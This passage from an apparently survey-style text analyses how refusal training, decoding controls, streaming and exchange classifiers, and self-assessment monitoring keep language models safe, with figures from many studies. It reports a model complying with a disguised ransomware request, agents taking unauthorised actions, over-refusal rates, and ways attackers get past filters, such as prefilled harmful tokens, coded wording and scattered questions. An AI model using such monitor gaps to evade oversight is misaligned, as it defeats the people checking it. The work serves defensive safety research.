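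The reasoning is also easier to review than a probe's score because it can include the rule the model applied. But it may not record the real cause of the decision. In tests by Ri and colleagues, about 74% of the passages where the reasoning seemed to change sides came when the outcome was already almost fixed, so a reviewer would think the model was still deciding how to respond when it had nearly settled on an answer.

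The extra computation goes almost entirely to harmless users' requests. With answer-then-check, a Qwen model used 361 more tokens on an average maths problem and 181 fewer on an average harmful request, because its refusals were short. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, the method uses about 18,000 fewer tokens on those and about 361 million more on the rest. Cao and colleagues also trained a version that skips the check on ordinary questions. It used only 9% more tokens than the original Qwen model on the maths problems and was about as safe as the full method. But this version has to decide which questions are ordinary before it has drafted anything.

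All of these training methods require access to the model's weights. A customer of a hosted model can only adjust its instructions and perhaps its reasoning effort. In the same tests, instructing GPT-4.1 to put safety before helpfulness raised its rate of safe responses from 43% to 79% and only slightly reduced the share of harmless prompts it answered. DeepSeek-V3's rate of safe responses rose from 35% to 80%, but the share of harmless prompts it answered fell from 93% to 81%.

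The same weights judge whether a request is safe and answer it, so anything that misleads the model when it answers may also mislead its judgment. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that gets a model to reason less, which makes it easier to attack. They note that software outside the model can be used to check for unusually short reasoning.

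## Training refusal into the probabilities of the next tokens

A model can refuse without writing out any reasoning. In ordinary safety training, developers show it harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until a refusal becomes the most likely continuation of such a request. The program then samples the refusal from the model's token probabilities, as it does any other response, with no component making a separate decision to refuse.

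Safety training raises the probability of refusing words by changing the model's weights rather than steering its activations. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and studying chat agents, measured the probabilities of the first token in responses from Llama-3 8B Instruct. On harmful requests, "I", which opens most of the model's refusals, had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless requests, the most likely first token was "Here", at 0.26.

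### A decision made in the opening words

To find out where in an answer safety training has its effect, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with the base models they came from. They took 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer, and calculated how far the two models' predictions differed at each position $t$ of the answer:

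$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability a model gives token $v$ after the request $x$ and the earlier tokens of the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the models give the same probabilities. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, it was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

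Suppose a safety-trained model refuses a certain harmful request with probability 0.99 at the first token, but only 0.02 once an answer has begun. The base model's probabilities are 0.10 and 0.01. If refusing and complying are the only options, the divergence between the two models is 2.2 at the first token and 0.004 later.

In 10,000 runs, the trained model starts to answer 100 times and carries on in 98 of them, so a tester would find it 99% safe. If an odd phrasing or a different sampling setting lowers its probability of refusing at the start from 0.99 to 0.50, the model gives 4,900 harmful answers. In the same conditions, it would give 500 if its probability of stopping after starting to answer were 0.90 instead of 0.02.

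Real models depend on their opening words in much the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues made the base model, which has no safety training, begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Llama-2-7B-Chat normally answered almost none of the requests, but when they started its response with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42% of the time. With forty tokens, it did so 57% of the time.

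Later systems have had the same weakness. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time once its response already contained 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Diffusion language models fill in a whole answer over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that their refusals were concentrated in the first 8% of those passes. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that such evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

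Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why training has this effect. First, people who write example answers don't naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so training has little to penalise there.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why refusal training is concentrated in the first tokens. After the words "I'm sorry, but I can't", even a base model predicts the rest of a refusal well. If the model gives the correct next token probability $p$, a training step raises that token's score in proportion to $1-p$, which is tiny when $p$ is near 1. Lyu and colleagues prove that if every later token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, those positions contribute to training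 only in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. In their measurements, though, later tokens had average probabilities of around 0.5, where the effect of training is weaker but far from zero. The theorem therefore explains a tendency, but probably not all of the concentration.

### Teaching a model to turn back

The direct remedy is to train on examples that go wrong and recover. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and minimised

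$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term trains the model to refuse after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. In half the cases $k$ was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the rest a random number up to 100. The second term preserves the model's original answers $y'$ to harmless requests $x'$ and had four times the weight of the first.

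| Test on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 tokens in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general usefulness barely fell. Its answers won 49.5% of comparisons with an older model, down from 51.8%. But the protection weakens further into an answer. When Zhang and colleagues started the answer with 500 tokens of harmful text, a Gemma 2 9B model trained this way refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set. Against one automated jailbreak method, it did no better than the original model.

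Lyu and colleagues extend the training to harmful text that appears anywhere in a response, including after a long refusal. For each example, they try 32 positions, pick the one from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and train the model to return to the refusal from there. When the harmful text came later in a response, their method failed 3% to 6% of the time, while the method of Qi and colleagues failed 18% to 34% of the time. The two methods performed about equally when the harmful text came at the start.

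*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that does preference training in stages. Without special recovery examples, the method suppressed unsafe tokens deep in the answer, between positions 20 and 100, 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did.

A model can also learn to take back what it has written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), the model emits a reset token after an unsafe start and begins again, and the software deletes the first attempt. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposes going back only as far as the unsafe passage, which keeps the rest of a long answer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model emits one token for the category of violation and another for how much to delete, and the operator can adjust how readily the model backtracks in each category. Users still see the unsafe text before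 it is deleted unless the operator delays showing the answer.

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse right after the marker tokens that open its turn. Zhang and colleagues use this shallow training without changing it. At regular intervals, their software copies the unfinished answer, inserts those markers again and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the answer continues. With 500 harmful tokens already in the answer, Gemma 2 9B refused 79% to 94% of the time, compared with at most 1.3% without the method. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate returned to above 95%.

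Checking this way once every 100 tokens increases the number of tokens the model writes by up to a fifth. A probe that reads the activations at the inserted markers uses less compute, takes about 25 milliseconds per check, and caught nearly everything.

The probe's success also suggests that the model still represents the harm after it has started to answer. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), a probe trained at the start of the answer did little better than chance later in the answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that activations at the latest written token were hard to separate, but their probes at the inserted markers were right more than 99.5% of the time on conversations like those in their training data.

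### What later training undoes

Refusals that depend on a few opening tokens are easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six training steps. The fine-tuning changed the probabilities of the first few tokens the most.

A customer can do the same damage by accident. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that a version of Llama 3.1 answered none of a set of harmful requests before fine-tuning, but answered 67% of those requests after it was fine-tuned on 100 ordinary, harmless instructions. Recovery training doesn't prevent this. Zhang and colleagues trained their recovery-trained Gemma model on harmless data for 50 steps, and its refusal rate with 100 harmful tokens already in its response fell from 90% to 10%.

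A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can protect the opening tokens while its customers train. Qi and colleagues designed a loss for this purpose:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\big(\beta_t \log \rho_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ shows how much likelier the training token has become than it was in the original safety-trained model. The loss multiplies the ordinary training step at position $t$ by

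$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \rho_t^{\beta_t}}$$

The weight on each token starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more likely, and it shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" sets $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for later tokens. If fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, for example, the ratio $\rho_t$ is 50. The weight is then 0.0008 at the third token, where training has nearly stopped, and 0.81 at the tenth.

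After training on the 100 harmful examples, the Llama model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. After training on the harmless task of summarising conversations, the figures were 3.2% and 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good as with the ordinary loss. Accuracy in school mathematics fell more, with 37.4% of answers correct instead of 41.7%, though Gemma's accuracy did not fall.

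*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes constraining the small set of tokens whose probabilities differ most between the safety-trained and base models, instead of constraining positions. Neither method helps once the weights are public, because whoever fine-tunes the model chooses the loss function. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) proposes building safety reflection into pretraining and describes deep alignment as an open problem.

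### Changing the probabilities while the model writes

An operator can leave the weights alone and adjust the token distribution instead. In SafeDecoding, which *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) explains, developers fine-tune a copy of the model as a safety expert and mix the two sets of probabilities:

$$p(y_t) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}}(y_t) + \alpha\,p_{\text{expert}}(y_t)$$

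If the model gives a refusing word a probability of 0.30 and the expert gives it 0.98, mixing the two equally gives 0.64. The expert is as large as the model, so running both roughly doubles the computation for each mixed token. The operator may need the expert only for the first few tokens. In *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes models with different vocabularies, safety stopped improving once the mixing covered the first six tokens.

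Forcing every answer to open with a refusal takes less computation but is crude. In the same paper's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, this handled 99% of one set of harmful requests safely, but it also raised the refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts from 10% to 29%. Mixing probabilities can also reduce over-refusal. *RISA* (2026) describes a method that does this using the difference between the model's probabilities with and without a prompt stressing safety.

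An operator's settings can weaken a refusal. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, makes unlikely tokens more likely, which gives more varied text but also increases the chance that the model won't choose the word that begins a refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) proposes choosing the most likely token at each of the first few steps to see whether the model is refusing, and raising the temperature only if it isn't.

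### A token that stands for refusal

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, give the decision a position of its own. They put a special "refuse" token before every refusal in the training data and a "respond" token before every other answer. The trained model then begins each reply by predicting one of the two, and the software chooses "refuse" when

$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T$$

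An operator can change the threshold $T$ without retraining, and can set it separately for each kind of refusal if each has its own token. Jain and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with five such tokens and set $T$ to 0.1 for the two kinds of refusal the model most often missed. Correct refusals rose from 85% to 90% for one kind and from 86% to 94% for the other, while wrong refusals stayed at about 12%. With one token for all refusals and the same threshold, the model refused 23% of the prompts it should have answered.

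Only one of the five kinds of request concerned safety, and the model already refused 99% of those requests. The others included incomplete questions and tasks that require abilities the model lacks. So the experiment shows that operators can tune refusals separately for each kind, but it provides little evidence about hard cases of harm.

The model also does not always follow the token it generates. After "refuse", it answered in 29 of 1,048 cases, often with a disclaimer that it has no opinions. After "respond", it refused in 46 of 323. The token's probability only roughly predicts how often the model will refuse, with an average error of 0.27 before correction and 0.23 after. An operator should therefore choose $T$ by testing on its own traffic.

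A special token can also make refusals more selective. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a model trained to refuse hazardous biology questions also refused ordinary virology questions. The researchers instead trained it to answer the hazardous questions when a special token was present and refuse them when it was absent. The model then answered many of the virology questions again, apparently because it had learned to base its refusals on the answer a question calls for. Anyone who can use the token can still get the dangerous answers, so the method is better suited to a company that can keep the token from its users than to one that publishes its model's weights.

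### Scoring the answer instead of sorting the request

All these methods still sort requests into those to answer and those to refuse, which works badly for dual-use requests. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked about igniting a firework compound, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

OpenAI's alternative is safe completion, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, developed and used in GPT-5. It builds on deliberative alignment. In the first stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models score the final answer for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

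$$r = h \cdot s$$

A complete but seriously harmful answer gets no reward, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help. A safe refusal with useful alternatives can score well. Because the reward multiplies helpfulness ($h$) by safety ($s$), greater helpfulness can offset a mild violation. For example, with made-up scores, a very helpful answer with a mild violation ($h=1$, $s=0.7$) scores higher than a fully safe but less helpful one ($h=0.6$, $s=1$). The safety model therefore has to mark down even small violations that matter.

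Yuan and colleagues compared two models resembling o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. In the controlled pair, safe completion improved safety on dual-use requests and made the safe answers slightly more helpful. GPT-5 was 9 percentage points safer than o3 on these requests. People also compared the answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy:

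| | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful answer | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

GPT-5's mistakes were also less serious than o3's. On biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence for the method. In that pair, safety on the biology prompts stayed the same while helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale. On openly malicious requests about illicit activity, safe completion did slightly worse than refusal training.

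A later test found that leaving out operational detail often doesn't make an answer safe. A burglar, for instance, can still learn where to look from an overview of how a security system fails. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 tasks, each in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions, and gave them to 20 models. On the ambiguous versions, high-level answers to the original question were unsafe 58% of the time, and direct answers 52%. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe 19% of the time.

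Small changes in wording also affected safety. When Uppaal and colleagues worded each ambiguous request in five ways, all five answers were safe for only 53% of the requests. GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness. When it gave an unsafe answer, it could often classify the request, if prompted separately, as one that needed a limited answer or a refusal. A language model graded the answers, and its harm scores on ambiguous requests were further from the human average than a typical person's, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

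### Cost and records

Trained refusal adds almost no computation at run time. It needs no second model or extra forward pass, and a refusal token adds only one token to each reply. Safe completion also happens as the model writes, so it avoids the separate step of rewriting a finished answer.

Training refusal into the token probabilities leaves the operator with a poor record of why the model answered. The operator can store the request, the answer and even the token probabilities, but if the answer was harmful, these may not show whether the model failed to detect the harm or random sampling led it to answer instead of refusing. Repeating the request may not show this either. When Jain and colleagues ran each of 1,379 prompts five times, the model without a refusal token was consistent in refusing or answering for only 81% of them, compared with 87% for the model with the token. An auditor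 therefore needs the original token probabilities or many repeated runs.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a way to get a better record from the same kind of training. The model writes a short assessment and a decision before its reply, and safety training changes the probabilities mostly in that passage. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, so the logged decision influences what the user receives.

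## Checking the answer as it is written or after it is finished

Trained refusal is weakest once a harmful answer has begun, but a separate filter can then read what the model has written. An operator can filter the finished answer before showing it, filter it while the model writes and stop it midway, or review it after the user has received it. Each method checks what the model wrote, so it can pass a harmless answer to a hostile question and still catch dangerous instructions that came from an innocent-looking one.

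### Holding text back or stopping it late

A filter on the finished answer has the most evidence to use. For example, a passage describing how a scam works may end by explaining how to recognise one, and only a check on the whole text can take both parts into account. However, the user sees nothing until the model has written the whole answer and the filter has checked it. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a 600-token answer takes 12 seconds to write, and the filter's running time is added to that.

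A streaming filter scores the answer as it grows. The software can show each token at once, or hold the latest tokens in a buffer while the filter scores what follows. Suppose the harmful part starts at token $h$, the score crosses the threshold at token $s$, and the buffer holds $b$ tokens. The user then sees about

$$\max(0,\ s - b - h)$$

harmful tokens. With $h=200$, $s=240$ and no buffer, 40 tokens get out, or roughly 30 words. A buffer of 50 tokens would hold them all back and delay the first word by a second. But if the filter needs 150 tokens of harmful text before it reacts, the same buffer lets 100 through.

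The operator can also delete text that is already on the screen. This works well enough for insults, but not for dangerous instructions, which the user may have read or copied. If another company's program received the answer, the operator can't delete it.

Streaming filters must be trained to judge unfinished text. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trains a monitor on 29,000 prompt-response pairs with labels on individual tokens. The monitor classifies each new token and stops the answer when the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset limit. A higher limit reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text reach the user.

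*Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes StreamGuard, a filter that predicts how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished answer would be and needs no labels for where the harm begins. StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe responses than a comparable filter trained with such labels, and stopped more of them on time. It needs only the text, so it can work with a model that another company hosts. However, an early forecast has some of the same uncertainty as judging a request, because the answer might have turned out harmless.

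### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first system of this kind, from January 2025, combined a classifier on the request with a streaming classifier on the answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training wrote examples of both permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The team then translated and paraphrased these examples, added known jailbreak styles, and trained the classifiers on the results.

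At every token, the answer classifier estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_t)$$

where $y$ is the label of the whole answer and $\ell$ penalises wrong predictions. The first term keeps the classifier practising ordinary next-token prediction, to stop it fitting the labels too closely.

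Sharma and colleagues could define $p_t$ as the score at token $t$ or as the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the filter works in use. If the scores run 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and the threshold is 0.5, the software stops at the second token, regardless of the third score. But training on the highest score can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token provides a training signal. The team therefore began with the individual scores and shifted gradually to the highest score, finishing three quarters of the way through training.

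They tested two versions:

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | About 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | Automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of training |
| Result | No report got all ten questions answered in half the detail an unguarded model gives | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% |
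| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers |
| Added computation | More than the improved version | 23.7% |

The two columns are easy to confuse. The system that people spent thousands of hours attacking refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. The low refusal figure comes from a different system, which those people never attacked. It is based on 5,000 conversations and amounts to about 19 extra refusals.

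The classifiers did less well in a public demonstration in February 2025. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, 339 people took part, and the system withstood their attempts for five days before four of them got past all eight levels. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a subject.

The answer classifier added protection beyond the request classifier. In a sample of prompts from people who had attacked the prototype, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% when the team added a request classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% figure is low because the attackers had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the filters. Even a model with no safety training answered in enough detail only 16% of the time.

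The classifier correctly flagged the answers in one report that at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag. 128 tokens is about a hundred words, enough for a short set of instructions.

### Reading the answer together with its request

The first answer classifier read the answer alone, so it could miss coded language when only the request defined the code. Suppose the same recipe-like answer follows 999 requests from cooks and one request in which "flavouring" stands for a chemical. A classifier that reads only the answer must give all 1,000 copies the same score, so no threshold can block the dangerous copy and let the others through. More training would not help, because the missing information is in the request.

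Request classifiers had the opposite weakness. Attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a long, harmless text and had the model put them together, so the full question first appeared when the model began to answer.

These disguises make the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The difference between the two is concerning because an attacker might find a third that reduces accuracy less.

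An exchange classifier closes both gaps by scoring the request first and then rereading it with each new batch of the answer. Storing the computation for the request keeps the extra computation manageable. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs by giving their existing request classifier the answer as well, with no special training method. They then paid people to attack both this system and the older pair of classifiers, using eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

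| | Separate request and answer classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |
| Attack queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| Serious vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 |
| Attacks that worked on all eight questions | 4, found after 27 hours on average | 1, found after 100 hours |
| Ordinary traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
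| Relative computing cost of the classifiers | 100 | 150 |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was less than half the other system's, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally robust and the 15 vulnerabilities fell at random across the queries, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time. A later two-stage system built from exchange classifiers had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier, so luck is less likely to explain the difference.

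The protected models also differed, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the earlier work found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. The classifiers differed too, which is harder to dismiss. The older pair used a smaller model to read answers, while the exchange classifier was built from Claude Haiku 3.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using a stronger model to read the answer, not from also showing it the request. The argument about coded language still holds, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement it explains.

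### Reviewing the conversation after delivery

A review after delivery can't prevent the first harmful answer, but it can use evidence that no single answer contains. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe one such system in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that a reviewer can notice patterns across them. Anthropic uses this system to monitor Claude's ability to operate a computer.

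Reading every conversation a second time takes a lot of compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that uses less, which Anthropic had been running since June. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether it refused, a priority for human review, and a one-sentence explanation.

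Having Claude check its own conversation takes little extra computation because the model's cache still holds the intermediate results for every earlier token, so they needn't be computed again. Claude has to process only the new instruction and write a few tokens, while a separate classifier would have to process its policy and the whole conversation from the start. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the added computation at under 2%.

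At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5's self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't account for harm that both missed. Claude's training makes such shared misses more likely. According to 凤凰网, Claude first learned to imitate assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for valid formatting and for getting the verdict, categories, refusal status and priority right.

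However, Claude did not depend entirely on examples of each kind of misuse. When the team removed cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, Claude still flagged nearly as many of those cases. Larger models also caught far more violations. Among four model sizes, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate.

Each night, Anthropic's software groups these flags by customer and sends accounts with several serious flags to the safety team. Anthropic doesn't use the flags to block answers as they appear. At this error rate, it is necessary to group the flags and to allow for how many conversations each account has. If false flags were independent, a harmless customer with 10,000 conversations a day would collect about 100 false flags daily, while one with 20 would have a 0.1% chance of collecting at least three.

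Anthropic has used self-assessment to find large-scale misuse that its other checks missed. According to 凤凰网, one customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate scams in which the swindler first wins the victim's trust. It has also recorded cases where Claude, working as an agent, did things its user had not authorised.

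### Can a misled model judge itself?

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the method has the model judge an answer it has just produced. A small separate classifier may understand less, but the attacker's prompt has not already led it to cooperate.

However, models often help with requests they can recognise as harmful. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested filters and general-purpose models, and found that Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of the queries it correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large more than half. Asking the model separately afterwards can reveal a judgment that it didn't act on. *难怪Claude突然封号* (2026), also from 凤凰网, describes an example that Anthropic published. A user presented a request for file-encrypting software as a company security exercise, then asked for a ransom note and a way to spread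 the program. Claude complied each time. In a hidden assessment, it then identified the ransomware, recorded that it had not refused, and gave the conversation the highest priority for review.

One example can't show how often this happens, and neither can the 78% figure, because it combines conversations where Claude refused with ones where it answered. Suppose Claude refuses 70 of 100 harmful requests and flags 63 of those 70. It then needs to flag only 15 of the 30 it answered, or half, to reach 78 flags in all. Somebody got help in those 30 conversations, so an operator should measure the flag rate for them separately.

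Results against active attackers support O'Shei. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, partly because attackers can learn from a block which wording to change. Silent review avoids this, which is a good reason to use self-assessment that way, but the attacker keeps the answer. O'Shei expects operators to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't argue its way past, and the remaining 54% success rate supports doing so.

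The hidden exchange doesn't appear in the chat or enter the later conversation, so a user whom Claude has wrongly flagged has no sign of it and no chance to explain. Users protested when Anthropic described the system, and one argued that users should decide for themselves what is moral.

### What a separate filter adds

Like a guard on requests, a separate filter on answers is independent of the model's training, so fine-tuning that weakens the model's refusals leaves the filter unchanged. Such a filter also lets an operator sell one model under different policies, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

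That independence doesn't make the filter precise. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards intervened in tasks that had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Those safeguards include a check on activations, so the loss isn't due to answer filtering alone. The paper adds that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the weaker model that takes over after a flag. An operator that hands flagged requests to a second model therefore has to protect that model too.

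The added computation has fallen from the original 23.7% to about 1%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the lower figure for a cascade in which a probe selects which exchanges go to the larger classifier.

A filter also has to be switched on to work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in coverage that a more accurate classifier would not have closed.

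A finished answer is easier to audit than a probe's score because people can read the same request and answer as the classifier, decide whether they break the policy, and count the classifier's mistakes. Self-assessment also supplies a category and a sentence of explanation, though the sentence may not give the real cause of the verdict. A streaming filter's log should contain both the text the model wrote and the text the user received. If it held only the verdict and the time of the flag, an auditor could not discover an error like the one that let 128 tokens through.

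## Comparing and combining places on the same traffic

Most tests of safety checks cover only one place and use their own prompts, attacks and model, so an operator can't rank the places by comparing published error rates. Hu and colleagues ran the same conversations through the same filter in three places, so those results can be compared directly.

### One filter in three positions

Trained annotators wrote 1,250 short English prompts involving sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, ranging from harmless to severe. The researchers sent 289 of them to GPT-4 and 961 to GPT-5.1, with other filtering switched off. People labelled each prompt and answer for harm, and judged whether the answer addressed the prompt. The filter was Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service, set to block anything it rated medium severity or worse.

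| Filter on | Usefulness | Harmful exposure | Turns blocked | Turns with a harmless prompt that ended in a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.00% | 3.68% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 49.76% | 3.28% |
| Answers only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 9.60% | 2.08% |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 52.08% | 5.20% |

The best position for the filter depends on the ceiling for harmful exposure. If the ceiling is 2.40% or higher, filtering answers is the most useful of the three designs. Between 1.28% and 2.40%, filtering answers lets too much harm through, and filtering requests is the most useful design that meets the ceiling. Between 0.96% and 1.28%, only the design that filters both requests and answers meets it. Below 0.96%, none of the three does.

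Filtering requests instead of answers prevents 14 more harmful answers in the 1,250 turns but loses 473 more useful ones, or about 34 for each harmful answer prevented. Filtering both prevents another 4 harmful answers and loses another 25 useful ones, or about 6 for each. So an operator that already has to filter requests to stay under its ceiling loses few additional useful answers by filtering answers too.

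The 473 lost answers are less serious than they sound, because the request filter blocked only 15 more harmless prompts than the answer filter did. Nearly all the other lost answers were safe replies to harmful prompts, often refusals specific enough to count as useful, and the user got a stock notice instead. For an operator who is content to show a stock notice to somebody who has typed a slur, the table's last column is more relevant, and there filtering answers leads by only 1.2 percentage points.

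Filtering answers did well largely because the models already replied safely to 581 of the 618 harmful prompts. The filter itself performed poorly on answers. It blocked only 16 of the 46 harmful ones, along with 104 that were not harmful. Filtering requests prevented 30 of the same 46 harmful answers.

One reason may be that the filter suits short, prompt-like text, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Their prompts averaged 19 words and the answers 205. Using one filter everywhere simplifies the comparison but puts answer filtering at a disadvantage. A filter built for long answers might meet a lower ceiling.

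Even an ideal request filter would have missed nine of the harmful answers, because they followed harmless prompts. One of these prompts was a single sentence about the history of the thumbscrew. In reply, GPT-4 described how the device crushes fingers.

### Other traffic and other models

The researchers repeated the comparison on ToxicChat, a public collection of user prompts, with GPT-5 writing the answers and a different filter. On 5,654 turns, filtering answers gave 92.55% usefulness and 0.62% exposure. Filtering requests gave 84.31% and 0.28%, and filtering both gave 83.20% and 0.19%. The order was the same as before, but the ceilings at which the best choice changed were much lower. Language models graded these answers using a rubric that the team had validated only on prompts. About half the prompts came from the filter's training data, though the order also held on the other half.

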